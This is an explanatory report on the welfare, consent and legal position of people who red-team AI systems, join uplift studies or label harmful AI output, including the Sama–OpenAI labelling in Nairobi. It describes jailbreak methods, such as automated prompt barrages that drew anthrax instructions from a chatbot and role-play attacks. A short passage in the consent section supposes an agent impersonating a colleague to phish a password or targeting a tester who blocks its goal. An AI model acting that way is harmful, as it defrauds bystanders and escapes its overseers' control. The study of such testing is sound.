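# Risks to the people who test and question dangerous AI systems, and the ethics of using volunteers

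## Why people are put in contact with dangerous AI systems, and what can happen to them

Companies and governments test AI systems partly to learn whether a system could help someone make a weapon, break into a computer network or manipulate other people. Software does much of this testing, and people do the rest by questioning a system, provoking it, reading what it produces, or trying to carry out its advice while researchers measure how far they get. The work exposes these people to some of the same dangers that prompted the tests, so it raises questions of research ethics and employment law as well as engineering.

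Most contact with dangerous AI systems happens through red-teaming or uplift studies. Red-teaming means testing an AI system by deliberately trying to make it produce harmful output or behave harmfully. A tester is an employee or contractor whose work is to question, provoke or review an AI system. An uplift study measures how much better people perform a task when they have access to an AI system, usually by choosing at random who gets access. The people in these studies are participants, because researchers measure their responses or performance.

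### What automated tests leave out

The standard automated test is a benchmark, a fixed set of scored questions. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) contrasts benchmarks, which score what a model writes, with trials that randomly give some people access to AI and measure how it affects their behaviour, performance or wellbeing. A high benchmark score does not guarantee an effect on people. A model may contain a great deal of information about virology and still leave a beginner no better at it, because the beginner asks the wrong question, misreads the answer or lacks the manual skill.

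Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* that earlier biology studies mostly asked people to describe an attack or a procedure, which is very different from carrying one out. They recruited ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government research laboratory, who had never worked in a biology laboratory, and asked them to put foreign DNA into *E. coli* bacteria and get the bacteria to make a protein. Five could use the internet and ChatGPT o1, an OpenAI model of the time, and the other five could use only the internet. Three of the five with AI finished on the first attempt, compared with one of the five without it. After a second attempt, the AI group's total rose to four. The paper gives the other group's total as three, but the retries it describes bring it only to two. The ratio of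 the success rates, one simple measure of uplift, therefore falls from 3 to either 2 or 1.3, depending on which total is correct. With groups of five, one person's result can change the ratio a lot. The researchers call the study a pilot and claim only that the results are consistent with uplift.

The observers' notes may be more useful than the score. In early runs, a version of ChatGPT that handled video and speech kept giving volunteers instructions to press a red button on equipment that had no red button. A written exam would have been very unlikely to catch that error. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) asks developers to publish scores for people alone, for the AI alone and for the two together, and to run rigorous human studies on the highest-priority risks. Developers have to measure the combined score in an experiment or estimate it, because they can't calculate it from the other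 two.

Persuasion and dependence are difficult to test for because the harm is a change in the person. In *Towards interactive evaluations for interaction harms in human-AI systems*, Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues (2025) note that finding manipulative language in an output does not establish that it influenced anybody's decision. Some effects may also build up over months of conversation in which each reply looks harmless. Ibrahim and colleagues accept simulated users, provided someone has checked the simulation against effects on real people. They add that once an experiment has linked a pattern in a model's replies to an effect on people, software can search for that pattern, which saves effort later. The case for exposing people is therefore strongest where nobody has yet measured the harm, and it weakens as measurements come in.

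Red-teaming relies on people's imagination and judgement. A tester might use white supremacists' coded language to see whether a model will write racist material, an example from *When Testing AI Tests Us*, by Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2025). Researchers have tried to automate this work, but whether an output is harmful often depends on context, and testers draw on their own experience to guess where to look for harmful ones.

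A New York Times report carried by The Indian Express described a Tuesday in 2026 at Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body with roughly 100 staff. Four experts asked a chatbot for the ingredients needed to make anthrax as a weapon. When the chatbot refused, they used their own algorithm to send it thousands of questions and prompts until it produced a list of materials and equipment with step-by-step instructions. The same team had recently needed about six hours to get hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest ChatGPT. The team passes such findings to the companies, which try to repair their safeguards. Software sent the thousands of prompts, but people chose the target, and someone with the right training still has to judge whether a recipe would work.

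Early writing on advanced AI described a confined system whose only link to the outside was one human questioner. The worry was what the system might talk that person into. Actual testing can involve many people. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) reports a study of whether an unreleased model helped non-experts with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear tasks. Researchers invited over 7,000 people, more than 2,000 registered, and 527 usable teams remained after vetting.

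### Employees, outsourced workers, participants and bystanders

How a person came to be near a dangerous system greatly affects what they can do about it. Employees test models as part of a job they applied for. At the AI Security Institute, staff below the senior leadership can earn up to £145,000 a year, and many of them turned down much higher pay at AI companies, so they did not take the work out of financial need.

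Outsourced workers do similar tasks for a firm that sells their labour to other companies. In SlashGear's *AI Can Be A Dangerous Tool*, a writer recalls rating AI output for third-party companies. Some tasks involved trying to get a model to break its own rules on offensive content. The writer had too little time to work carefully and never knew whose model it was. A worker harmed in that position would have trouble naming the company behind the product.

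Participants join a study, normally after reading and signing a description of it. A bystander is someone who is affected by a test or study without taking part or consenting, such as a stranger who receives a deceptive email from a system being tested.

| Position | Who chose the risk | Pay | Freedom to stop | Whom they might sue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employee | The employer sets the task; the employee took the job | Salary | Can ask for other duties, or resign | The employer, though in many places a compensation scheme replaces the lawsuit |
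| Outsourced worker | A client company, sometimes unknown to the worker, who accepts the task | Usually by the hour or the task | Can decline work and lose the income | The contracting firm; the AI company is harder to reach |
| Participant | Researchers design the risk; the participant agrees to it | Nothing, or a fee | At any time | The institution that runs the study |
| Bystander | Other people | Nothing | None, and may not know that a test is under way | The institution behind the test, if they find out and can show harm |

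The last column is a rough guide, since statutory duties vary with the country and the contract. People can also hold two positions at once. The Los Alamos volunteers were both employees and participants, and an employee may find it awkward to refuse a study that the employer runs. Pendse and colleagues report that Anthropic used several measures of well-being to study its red-teamers, which made them participants as well as testers.

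### What can happen to them

Distressing content is the most familiar hazard. Evan Selinger and Brenda Leong, who red-teamed AI systems and wrote about it in the Boston Globe in January 2024, expected to remember a dead face, swinging by its hair, for "way too long". Other testers have reported lasting mental strain. Skill doesn't protect testers, because successful red-teaming turns up worse and worse material, as *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) points out. The paper also found little empirical research on the psychological effects, so nobody could then say how common serious injury was.

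A system can also change what people believe or how much they rely on it. Ibrahim and colleagues give the example of someone who relies on a sympathetic chatbot for mental health support and puts off seeing a professional. This harm is unintended in ordinary use, but researchers studying dependence may want to measure it, and would then have to watch it develop and decide when to step in.

Different people are usually exposed to dangerous knowledge and to dangerous materials. The testers in London had obtained instructions for a biological weapon by the end of Tuesday, and they will still have that knowledge when their contracts end. A laboratory volunteer may learn nothing secret and still get hurt. If an AI system invents a red button, the volunteer can't press it, but if it makes up a setting for a real centrifuge, using that setting could injure someone. Romero-Severson and colleagues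 therefore put safety ahead of every other criterion for choosing a laboratory task. They would rule out any task that uses hazardous materials directly or in which a likely mistake could create them.

Testers also face legal risks, which get less attention. A tester who checks whether an image generator will produce sexual images of children may end up with images that it is a crime to possess in many countries. Good intentions may be no defence unless the law or the authorities have made an exception for such work.

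Finally, an agent, meaning an AI system that takes actions such as sending messages or running code, can target a specific person. An agent told to obtain a password during a simulated attack might write to a real employee of an outside firm, pose as a colleague and ask for it. The employee would then be the target of a fraud attempt without having agreed to take part. An agent could also target a tester who is preventing it from reaching its goal.

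### Consent, review and the duty of care

Medicine had to address the ethics of experiments on people long before anyone tested chatbots. In the Tuskegee study, American researchers followed untreated syphilis in disadvantaged rural Black men and withheld effective treatment to avoid interrupting the project. A 1974 US law created a national commission to identify the principles that should govern research on human beings. The commission set out these principles in *The Belmont Report* (1979), which the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) still publishes.

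The commission settled on three principles. Respect for persons means treating people as able to make up their own minds, and protecting those who are less able to. Beneficence is an obligation to do no harm, and to maximize possible benefits and minimize possible harms. Justice concerns who bears the burdens of research and who gets the benefits, and the commission warned against choosing people because they are easy to reach or manipulate. It acknowledged that the principles don't settle every case. Risks to the volunteer normally carry special weight, but society's interest in the knowledge can sometimes justify them, provided that the researchers protect the volunteer's rights. Uplift studies closely fit this case, because the public may gain a good deal from the result and the participant very little.

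Informed consent follows from respect for persons. It is voluntary agreement by someone who understands what will happen, what the risks are and that they may stop. The commission divided it into information, comprehension and voluntariness, and AI testing makes each of these harder to achieve.

- Researchers with an unreleased model do not know everything it will write, so they can describe some risks only in general terms. The commission suggested asking what a reasonable volunteer would want to know, given that the procedure is not for the volunteer's own good and that perhaps nobody fully understands it.
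- An uplift study in biology often recruits people precisely because they know no biology. Those people are badly placed to judge how dangerous a biological procedure is, and the commission held that the duty to check comprehension grows with the risk.
- Voluntariness requires freedom from coercion and from undue influence, including pressure from people in authority. The chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear study recruited partly through professors and student mailing lists. That is no evidence of pressure, but a student may hesitate to ignore a professor's invitation.

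The right to stop at any moment gives participants limited protection here, because they will still have read whatever was on the screen before they left.

In some studies, researchers cannot tell participants everything beforehand. An experiment on persuasion may fail if people know which of their opinions the researchers hope to shift. Under the Belmont principles, researchers may withhold information only if the study requires it, the undisclosed risks are no more than minimal, and there is an adequate plan for debriefing participants where appropriate. Debriefing means telling participants after a study what the researchers did, correcting any false beliefs it gave them, and offering help.

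In an ethics review, an independent committee, called an institutional review board in the United States, examines a study before it begins. The committee judges whether the risks are justified, and it should also ask whether the study needs human volunteers at all, given what automated tests can and cannot measure. The Los Alamos researchers obtained their board's approval and written consent from every volunteer, and they had observers watch for safety. They add that American rules may not require formal review when a study has no federal funding, though they recommend it anyway. A company that pays for its own uplift study may therefore be free to skip the review.

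These protections exist for people whom researchers study. In ordinary red-teaming, researchers study the model, and the tester is simply at work. The duty of care protects testers instead. It is an institution's obligation to take reasonable steps against foreseeable harm to people its work affects, so it can also cover bystanders, who sign no form and get no debriefing. Pendse and colleagues base their case for protecting testers on occupational safety, where the employer must identify hazards and guard against them. They also cite OpenAI's guidance on outside testers, which calls for mental health resources, fair pay and informed consent. Volunteer and crowdsourced testers have no employer in the usual sense. According to *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem*, they get whatever support the organisers are willing to provide.

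## Employees who provoke models into harmful output

An employee who red-teams a model repeats a short cycle. In *When Testing AI Tests Us*, Pendse and colleagues describe the tester playing somebody who would misuse the system, thinking through the harm that could follow, and documenting what the model produced. They call this interactional labour because the tester helps to make the disturbing material. A social media content moderator, by contrast, mostly reviews material that other people made. Different parts of the cycle can cause different strains, so a protection that suits one part may do nothing for another.

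### A red-teaming session, step by step

The tester first takes on a role, which usually means working out who might misuse the system, learning how that person writes, and typing in their voice. Some testers play victims. Microsoft's red team played users in distress, including one who had lost a loved one and one who intended to self-harm, to see how a chatbot would respond (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, 2025).

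Testers also draw on their own experiences. Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, asked students and graduates of universities outside Seoul, whom many South Koreans look down on, to make chatbots express that prejudice. One participant, who had worked as a private tutor, asked a chatbot to imagine a parent who interviews a tutor from such a university and then phones a friend to disparage the tutor.

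People who play a role for a long time can find it harder to separate themselves from the part. Pendse and colleagues cite actors who played patients with depression for medical trainees and then developed similar symptoms in daily life.

The tester then tries to get the harmful output. The first request often fails, so the tester rewords it, changes the scenario or continues the conversation. Attempts in the South Korean study averaged 6.7 turns, and the longest took 26. When an attempt succeeds, the model has written something vile because the tester found a way to ask for it. This could cause moral injury, which is lasting distress from having done, or failed to prevent, something against one's own values. Testers know they have hurt nobody, but Pendse and colleagues report, citing earlier research by Zhang and colleagues, that the better testers were at the job, the worse they felt about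 themselves.

The tester then has to read or watch the result, which risks secondary trauma, meaning trauma symptoms caused by repeated exposure to accounts or images of harm done to others. The people in a generated image don't exist, which may soften the effect, but this did not reassure the red-teamers Selinger and Leong, who expected to keep remembering a generated face.

To document harmful output, testers have to reread it slowly and closely, even if they would rather look away. Kim and colleagues had each participant rate how harmful the output was, name the stereotype, explain the rating, save the whole conversation and mark the passage on which they based their judgment.

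The tester then repeats this work, perhaps for months. Repetition can cause desensitisation, a weaker emotional reaction to things that used to upset the person. This makes the day easier to get through, but a desensitised tester may also underrate how bad an output is and may remain numb outside work. Repetition can also make the work feel pointless, since people can always think of another way to misuse a model.

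Confidentiality makes this harder to bear. Companies often require testers to sign non-disclosure agreements, which hide newly found weaknesses from attackers but also prevent testers from explaining a bad day to a friend or partner. Pendse and colleagues suggest that an agreement covering a vulnerability may not cover how the tester felt while finding it. That could well be right, but a tester would be wise to get written confirmation before relying on it.

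### What researchers have measured

Pendse and colleagues argue that employers should protect red-teamers before injuries accumulate, because red-teaming resembles parts of four other occupations with recognised mental health risks. They recruited no red-teamers, gave no questionnaires and report no rate of illness, so their paper is not evidence of how common trauma is among testers.

Pendse and colleagues cite Zhang and colleagues' interviews and a Boston Globe essay by Selinger and Leong for reports of guilt, nightmares, intrusive thoughts, hypervigilance and symptoms of post-traumatic stress disorder among red-teamers. These accounts are good evidence that the work hurts some people, but they can't establish what proportion of testers it hurts. However, Pendse and colleagues also mention that the red-teamers whose well-being Anthropic tracked felt positive about their tasks.

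The paper relies on more distant comparisons to support its claim that taking part is worse than watching. American veterans who had killed in war had more symptoms of post-traumatic stress than other veterans, even after researchers allowed for how much violence each had seen. Slaughterhouse workers have high rates of depression and anxiety. Both comparisons involve real killing, which is very different from typing a prompt.

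A virtual-reality version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment is a closer comparison. Participants gave what they knew to be fake electric shocks to a computer-generated learner, yet still showed physical signs of stress. Those who could communicate with the learner only through text showed less stress, but still more than at baseline. The experiment makes it plausible that mistreating something unreal could upset a tester. It is much weaker evidence of lasting injury, because the reactions it recorded were to the task itself.

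Kim and colleagues had paid volunteers, not employees, fill in psychological scales before and after spending 45 minutes red-teaming a chatbot. They selected 20 of the 117 people who expressed interest, after using a trauma questionnaire to exclude anyone who already had certain symptoms. Together the participants attempted 82 attacks and judged 52 of them successful.

Distress, which participants rated from 0 to 100, rose sharply. The effect size was 1.08, so the average rise was slightly larger than the standard deviation of the individual changes. Negative emotions rose almost as much, with an effect size of 0.996. Participants also became more conscious of the stigma attached to their universities (0.708). Their esteem for their own group fell, but the drop was barely statistically significant (p = 0.049), and the researchers tested ten outcomes.

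Individual self-esteem did not change significantly. The researchers describe it as stable, which is a little too strong, because the average dropped slightly and the study could easily have missed a moderate fall. With 20 people, a change has to reach an effect size of about 0.47 to be significant in this kind of test.

The study had no control group, which limits conclusions about what raised participants' distress. Participants rated the effort at 8.4 out of 10, and 45 minutes of hard, frustrating work on a harmless subject might also have distressed them. They completed the second set of scales right after the task and before a breathing exercise, so the scores don't show how quickly they recovered or whether the exercise helped.

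Five of the 20 participants interviewed reacted badly enough that the researchers recommended follow-up support. They described a pounding heart, shame, or a feeling that their future might not turn out well. Nobody later reported sustained distress. Participants also described a sense of agency from protecting other people like themselves, and 14 of the 20 said the session was too short. That last figure matters to employers because it suggests that people absorbed in a task may not stop when stopping would be good for them.

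Professional testers could be affected less than these volunteers, because they are used to the work and most of the abuse they elicit isn't aimed at their own group. But they could also be affected more, because they do the work day after day and some of them handle far worse material than insults about universities.

Pendse and colleagues use survey figures from content moderators. Spence and colleagues surveyed 188 moderators and found that those who were exposed to distressing content more frequently reported more sustained distress. Pendse and colleagues give the share with moderate to severe distress as "only 93.1%". "Only" is an odd word for such a high percentage, which suggests a mistake in the wording or the number. The figure should be checked against the original survey before anyone uses it in a risk assessment. The survey association also doesn't show that exposure caused the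 distress, and a survey of current moderators may miss those who had already quit.

The link between exposure and distress among moderators probably applies to red-teamers better than any specific percentage does. Moderators may have to screen thousands of graphic images or videos a day, many of them showing real victims. Participants in the South Korean study made about four attacks each in 45 minutes. Testers see much less harmful material than moderators but have to think it up themselves, and no study described here directly compares the two kinds of exposure.

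### Practices borrowed from four occupations

Actors use a routine called de-roling to get out of a part. An actor might imagine the character as a friend who lent them certain traits, and then give those traits back. Pendse and colleagues accept that few testers will want to think of an imaginary extremist as a friend, and suggest that they instead picture the malicious user as a separate person who works alongside them. Actors also talk with one another about how a part felt. They call this debriefing too, but it differs from the debriefing that researchers owe to participants.

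The paper recommends that employers hold regular meetings of this kind, where testers discuss both how they made an attack work and how it felt. Actors ideally de-role in a separate room, but many testers work from home, so Pendse and colleagues propose a separate chat application or a separate computer profile under another name. They would also like a cross-company organisation, modelled on the American actors' union SAG-AFTRA, that could bargain for paid de-roling time and help contractors get health insurance.

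Mental health professionals can suffer from compassion fatigue, a loss of sympathy from dealing with other people's suffering all day. Some therapists protect themselves by regarding each case as part of a larger effort, and Pendse and colleagues think testers could do the same. They also suggest seeing a talent for devising attacks as mischief and creativity rather than a sign of bad character. Social workers cope better when their caseloads are varied, so they recommend that red team managers vary each tester's projects.

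The idea of treating exposure like a dose of radiation, which a person should monitor and limit, comes from conflict photographers. In one technique, photographers write down in advance how stress usually shows in their behaviour, emotions, beliefs about their work and physical health. Someone who knows they drink more or miss deadlines under stress can then recognise the signs early. Before looking at bad material, photographers may talk to a colleague who has seen something similar, or imagine bulletproof glass in front of the screen. News organisations sometimes appoint a staff member to notice distress and direct people to help, and the paper suggests employing current or former red-teamers part-time to do this.

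Content moderators shrink images and mute videos, which are much more upsetting with sound. According to the research that Pendse and colleagues review, moderators also find it helpful to talk to one another. Many are reluctant to see the counsellors their employers provide. Some fear that the counsellor will report back to the employer, and others don't want to upset the counsellor by describing what they have seen.

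In one survey by Spence and colleagues, moderators who talked to coworkers had lower distress, as did those who had access to mental health services. Those who used the services did not have significantly lower distress. People who seek counselling are often already suffering the most, so this result doesn't show that counselling fails. The paper's proposals follow fairly closely from this evidence: paid peer supporters, written exercises for people who don't want to talk, counsellors who are clearly independent of the employer, and regular updates on the safety features that came out of a tester's work.

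None of these occupations exactly matches red-teaming. An actor has a script and an audience that knows it is watching a performance. A photographer records something that would have happened anyway, whereas a tester causes the output, so the paper's suggestion that testers think of themselves as "bearing witness" is rather strained. The paper reports no trials of these practices on red-teamers. Muting the sound is free and very unlikely to do harm, so an employer need not wait for a trial. Changes of attitude deserve more suspicion, because they are meant to make testers feel better about an amount of exposure that the employer could reduce.

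### Deadlines, managers and support

The most detailed accounts of daily working conditions come from China. Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, interviewed 17 people who did red-teaming or closely related work, some as employees and others as contractors or university researchers. They recruited them through social media and then through the interviewees' own contacts, so the interviews describe how pressure arises but not how common it is.

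Much of the pressure came from the timing of the tests. Eleven interviewees said that testing began only after the software had been built, and four said that it sometimes came just before release. A serious finding at that stage means expensive repairs and a delayed launch. One contractor recalled that on the fifth day of a test his boss hinted that they should let the blue team, the people defending the system, win. Another worked on a weather forecasting product. Managers enjoyed his team's fake disaster reports and thought of using them for publicity. When the team then showed that it could shut down the system's sensors, and the defenders had no remedy, the managers furiously ordered the attacks to stop. Counselling about images would not address the hostility these testers faced for doing their jobs well.

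Most companies in the study offered no formal psychological support. One tester said his employer's attitude was that "we have to take responsibility for maintaining our own mental health". Colleagues looked after one another informally, and at least one felt guilty about adding to the others' burden.

A woman at an online retailer described how her company assigned the job of checking AI-generated pornography. At first, mostly men did it, but some left or got other duties after finding that it affected their private lives. Managers regarded women as steadier and less likely to resign, and over time the women were doing all of the work. This is one person's account of one company, but the same thing could happen anywhere that managers move people only when they complain, because those who don't complain end up with more of the exposure.

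Staff at large American companies have also spoken about the strain. Aaron Grattafiori, Ivan Evtimov, Joanna Bitton and Maya Pavlova red-teamed Meta's Llama 3 models and presented the work at the DEF CON hacker convention in 2024. According to Pendse and colleagues, they asked the audience to "be kind to your red teams!" because red-teamers handle some of the worst subjects. Bullwinkel and colleagues, writing about their own team at Microsoft, acknowledge that testers may see a disproportionate amount of disturbing content. They say that red teams need mental health resources and processes that let people disengage, and that their team uses research on well-being to shape its practices. They give no figures on how often people disengage or how the staff are doing.

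The freedom to disengage does little for employees who aren't in a position to use it. In *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge*, an essay that draws on their wider research into this kind of labour, Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues (2024) note that in-house testers usually have secure jobs but may not be able to refuse a red-teaming request. The legal right to refuse dangerous work is a separate matter and varies by country. Gillespie and colleagues also observe that much red-teaming takes place outside the well-known dedicated teams. Three of the people Ren and colleagues interviewed were engineers who did it on top of their usual jobs. A company that supports only its official red team would probably overlook people like them.

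### Whether software can take over the exposure

Software can already do much of this work, which may spare people some of the harm. Bullwinkel and colleagues use PyRIT, a free Microsoft toolkit that can write variations on a prompt, run whole attacks and score the responses. It lets the team test far more than it could by hand and estimate how often a given failure occurs. They nevertheless insist that it should not replace people, arguing that specialised subjects need experts, that ideas of harm differ between cultures, and that only a person can tell whether a response would make someone uncomfortable.

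These conclusions come from an experienced team's judgment, not from an experiment that compared people with software. They also date from early 2025, and AI judges have improved since. Even then, the Microsoft team found that an AI judge worked well for simple tasks such as spotting hate speech or explicit sexual content, but was less reliable in medicine, cybersecurity and weapons. Hate speech and sexual content are among the things that upset people most, whereas a chemical procedure may be dangerous but seldom distresses the expert who checks it. Software may therefore be able to spare testers some of the most upsetting material, even if experts are still needed.

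Employees who had tried such tools were less impressed. Ren and colleagues report the views of 15 red-teamers on automation. Of these, 11 had high hopes for it but did not rely on the available tools, which they found inaccurate or unsuited to their needs. One of them also pointed out that people label harmful content to train the software that is supposed to protect people from labelling it. Some of the exposure therefore moves to the labellers, who are often outsourced workers. *Worker Discretion Advised* (2025), a study with 15 task designers, 11 crowdworkers and 3 platform representatives, found that the three groups expected different things from warnings shown before such tasks.

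Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, used an AI model to make 22,500 attacks on five target models, including itself, to learn how the wording of instructions affects the results. That left 20,812 usable responses, far too many to read, so another AI model scored them. The researchers still read some of the output to understand it, which exposed them to stories of murder, abuse and self-harm. They conclude that people who review automated red-teaming face similar exposure to people who do it by hand.

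They did not measure this, and whether it is true depends on how much the reviewers read. About 17% of the attacks succeeded, producing roughly 3,600 harmful responses. A reviewer who read one in twenty of those would read 180. The 20 volunteers in South Korea elicited 52 in about 15 hours of combined work. The comparison is rough, because the two studies counted success differently and the texts were not equally disturbing, but it shows how automation could increase the amount of harmful text one person reads, even though that person no longer has to write any of it.

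Automation should reduce the risk of moral injury, because employees no longer have to role-play or provoke the harmful output themselves. It does much less to reduce secondary trauma if somebody still has to read the output. Pendse and colleagues add that software will tend to find the kinds of harm already well represented in its training data. People would then be left with the strangest and most extreme cases, so each hour of their work might be worse than it is now.

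A team can limit the reading by having people check a sample. Suppose a reviewer reads 100 randomly chosen responses that the software flagged as harmful and finds 10 false alarms. The estimated error rate is 10%, with a margin of about 6 percentage points either way. To halve that margin, the reviewer would have to read 400 responses in total. Because more certainty requires more exposure, the team should decide how much certainty it needs before anyone starts reading. Checking the responses that the software passed as safe is easier on the reviewer, since most of them will be harmless.

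Feffer and colleagues' paper also shows how easily an institution can overlook its own staff. Its ethics statement says that the simulations raise none of the concerns about exposure that a study with human participants would, because they involved none. In the next paragraph, the researchers describe what they had to read. Both statements are accurate because ethics review protects participants rather than researchers.

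### An illustrative exposure budget

An employer could combine these ideas in an exposure budget, which limits how much disturbing material a person handles each day and each week. The figures below are invented to show the arithmetic and should not be used as safe limits, which nobody has yet established for red-teamers.

| Material | Points per minute |
|---|---|
| Insulting or prejudiced text | 1 |
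| Detailed text about violence or abuse | 3 |
| Graphic images or video | 6 |

In this example, the limit is 240 points a day and 720 a week, and nobody works on disturbing material for more than 30 minutes without a 15-minute break away from the screen. On Monday, a tester spends an hour in two blocks on prejudiced text (60 points), half an hour on violent text (90 points) and 15 minutes on graphic images (90 points). The tester has then reached the daily limit after an hour and three-quarters of exposure, and spends the rest of the day on work that involves no disturbing material, such as writing code or planning the next test. Three days like this reach the weekly limit.

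The budget is perhaps most useful for planning. A project that needs 600 minutes of image review by Friday will use 3,600 points, or five people's budgets for the week. A manager with only three testers has 2,160 points, enough for 360 minutes, so the review would take one and two-thirds weeks. The manager can find two more people, postpone the release, or use software to cut the review to 300 minutes, which three people can manage. Without a budget, three people would probably do the work of five, and the extra work would go unrecorded.

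Rotation requires more staff. If each tester does four weeks of this work and then two weeks of something else, only two-thirds of the team is available in any week, so keeping five people on the images at all times takes a team of eight. The rota should follow the exposure log, because a rota based on complaints could repeat what happened at the online retailer.

Points can't fully measure how material affects a tester. A single image may stay with someone for years, and a mild text may distress a tester whose own history it resembles. Testers therefore need to be able to stop before they reach the limit, without giving a reason or harming their appraisals. They also need a limit, because most of the volunteers in South Korea would have carried on.

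The weights in the table are guesses, but an employer could improve them. Testers could rate their distress from 0 to 100 before and after each block, as Kim and colleagues' participants did, and again the next morning to check whether it had passed. After a few months, the employer could see from the ratings which material causes the most distress and whether the breaks are long enough. Staff may not answer honestly if their manager can see their scores, so an independent clinician should hold them and give the employer only team totals. In a team of three, even a total may reveal who is struggling, so the clinician would have to wait until there were ratings from more people or more weeks to combine.

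## Outsourced workers and crowdworkers who provoke and label harmful output

An exposure budget works only if whoever sets it knows what material people will see and controls how long they spend on it. Outsourcing usually splits that knowledge and control between two companies. An AI company chooses the material and pays for the results, while a contractor hires the workers, sets their targets and arranges any counselling. Crowdworkers, who pick up small paid tasks through websites such as Amazon's Mechanical Turk, often have no employer.

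Two projects that began in November 2021 show how much conditions could differ. In Nairobi, employees of the outsourcing firm Sama labelled violent and sexual text for OpenAI. In the United States, Anthropic paid crowdworkers to provoke its models into harmful replies. Both projects ended in 2022, so they are poor evidence of how these companies work now.

### Labelling text for OpenAI in Nairobi

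GPT-3, the model that preceded ChatGPT, tended to produce violent, sexist and racist remarks because it was trained on text scraped from the internet. OpenAI built a second AI system to recognise such material and block it before users saw it. To train this system, OpenAI needed thousands of examples that people had read and labelled.

*OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (Perrigo, 2023), a TIME investigation, is based on hundreds of pages of internal documents, including payslips, and on interviews with four of the workers. The documents are good evidence about pay and contracts. All four interviewees said the work had scarred them mentally, but this is weaker evidence of injury, because there were about three dozen workers and these four had chosen to talk to a reporter.

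Sama divided the workers into three teams, for sexual abuse, hate speech and violence. The passages ran from about 100 words to well over 1,000, and some described child sexual abuse, torture or suicide in graphic detail. Workers couldn't skim them, because a label could depend on a detail. One worker asked OpenAI's researchers whether a story counted as sexual violence if the victim of a rape later seemed to respond willingly. The document that recorded her question contains no answer. Another worker, who described the experience as "torture", had recurring visions after reading about a man who abused a dog in front of a young child.

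Three employees said that Sama expected workers to read 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, while Sama put the figure at 70. A worker would have just over two minutes for each passage at 250, and nearly eight at 70.

OpenAI's spending allows a rough check of these figures. The company said the contracts came to about $150,000, and it paid Sama $12.50 an hour, which would cover 12,000 hours, or some 1,330 nine-hour shifts. At Sama's figure of 70 passages a shift, the workers would have labelled about 93,000 passages, and at 150 about 200,000. Perrigo reports that OpenAI sent tens of thousands of passages, which fits Sama's figure better. But if several people labelled each passage, as often happens in such projects, the workers' figures would fit too.

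Most of the workers were in the most junior grade, with a basic salary of about $170 a month. Sama added roughly $70 a month because the content was explicit, and paid commission for accuracy and speed. According to Perrigo, junior workers took home between $1.32 and $1.44 an hour, and the senior workers who checked the labels could reach $2. The legal minimum for a receptionist in Nairobi was $1.52, though if that figure is before tax, comparing it with take-home pay is slightly unfair to Sama. Sama said pay ranged from $1.46 to $3.74 after tax, but declined to say which jobs paid the most. It also said that the $12.50 had to cover infrastructure, benefits and team leaders as well as wages.

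This pay structure made it expensive for workers to avoid the material. The bonus for explicit content made up more than a quarter of a junior worker's pay before commission, and workers earned more commission by reading faster.

Sama offered counselling, but all four interviewees said the sessions were unhelpful and that pressure to be productive made them rare. Two said they could attend only in groups, and one said managers repeatedly refused requests for a private session. A Sama spokesperson denied that workers were limited to group sessions and said licensed therapists were available at any time, individually or in groups. Both accounts could be partly true if workers were entitled to counselling but had no time to attend.

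The arrangement collapsed in February 2022, after Sama started a separate pilot to collect sexual and violent images for OpenAI. Sama delivered 1,400 images for $787.50. A billing document listed some under the category OpenAI used for child sexual abuse. If the document is accurate, workers handled images that are illegal under American law. Sama said that OpenAI had mentioned illegal categories only after the work began. OpenAI said that it had never wanted such images, that there had been a miscommunication and that it had not opened the files.

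Sama cancelled all its work for OpenAI eight months early. Managers also gave employees a different reason, which was that TIME had just published a damaging report on Sama's Facebook moderators. At a meeting, workers objected that the job "was a way to provide for our families". The cancellation ended their exposure to harmful content, but most of them moved to lower-paid work without the bonus, and others lost their jobs.

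### Who is responsible when a contractor employs the workers

OpenAI decided what the Nairobi teams would read, but told TIME that it had set no productivity targets and that Sama was responsible for pay and mental health. It had understood that Sama offered private counselling, limited exposure, gave sensitive material to trained people and let anyone refuse work without penalty. Those would have been decent protections, but a client has little reason to rely on such an understanding unless it checks with the workers.

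Subcontracting also gives both companies reasons to neglect the problem. The contractor may be unable to bill for time that workers spend in counselling instead of labelling. The client can't see that a worker in Nairobi has stopped sleeping, and the contractor may not know how disturbing the next batch of text will be. OpenAI does not disclose the names of its outsourcing firms, so outsiders have trouble working out which company should be held responsible for what.

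The lawsuits that followed in Kenya concern people who moderated Facebook posts for Sama, not those who labelled text for OpenAI, but they test whether a technology company can leave the welfare of such workers to its contractor. Daniel Motaung, a South African moderator, sued Sama and Facebook's owner, Meta, in 2022, alleging poor conditions, irregular pay and that Sama had dismissed him for trying to form a union. The Columbia Journalism Review credits Perrigo's reporting on the moderators with prompting a lawsuit and a successful vote to unionise. *In Nairobi's Silicon Savanna, African workers are taking on Big Tech* (Hellerstein, 2023) describes moderators for TikTok, Meta and ChatGPT making common demands of the companies.

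Sama stopped moderating for Facebook in early 2023, and about 185 of the moderators it had dismissed filed a second case. They allege that Majorel, the contractor that took over, would not consider them for the same jobs. Meta argued in both cases that it had no activities in Kenya and was not the direct employer.

The moderators won an early victory in June 2023, when Judge Byram Ongaya found that Facebook was their "true employer". Foxglove (2023), a British organisation that supports the claimants, believes this was the first such ruling in the world. The labour court also suspended the moderators' dismissals and ordered that their pay continue during the case.

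Meta did not pay the moderators as ordered, and in December 2023 another judge ruled that its failure was not deliberate contempt of court, according to DW's *Kenya* (2023). By then mediation had failed because the moderators considered the offer too low. In September 2024 the Court of Appeal allowed the cases against Meta to proceed in Kenya, but it refused to keep the dismissals suspended and the moderators paid in the meantime, as TRT World's *Meta can be sued over poor working conditions* reports.

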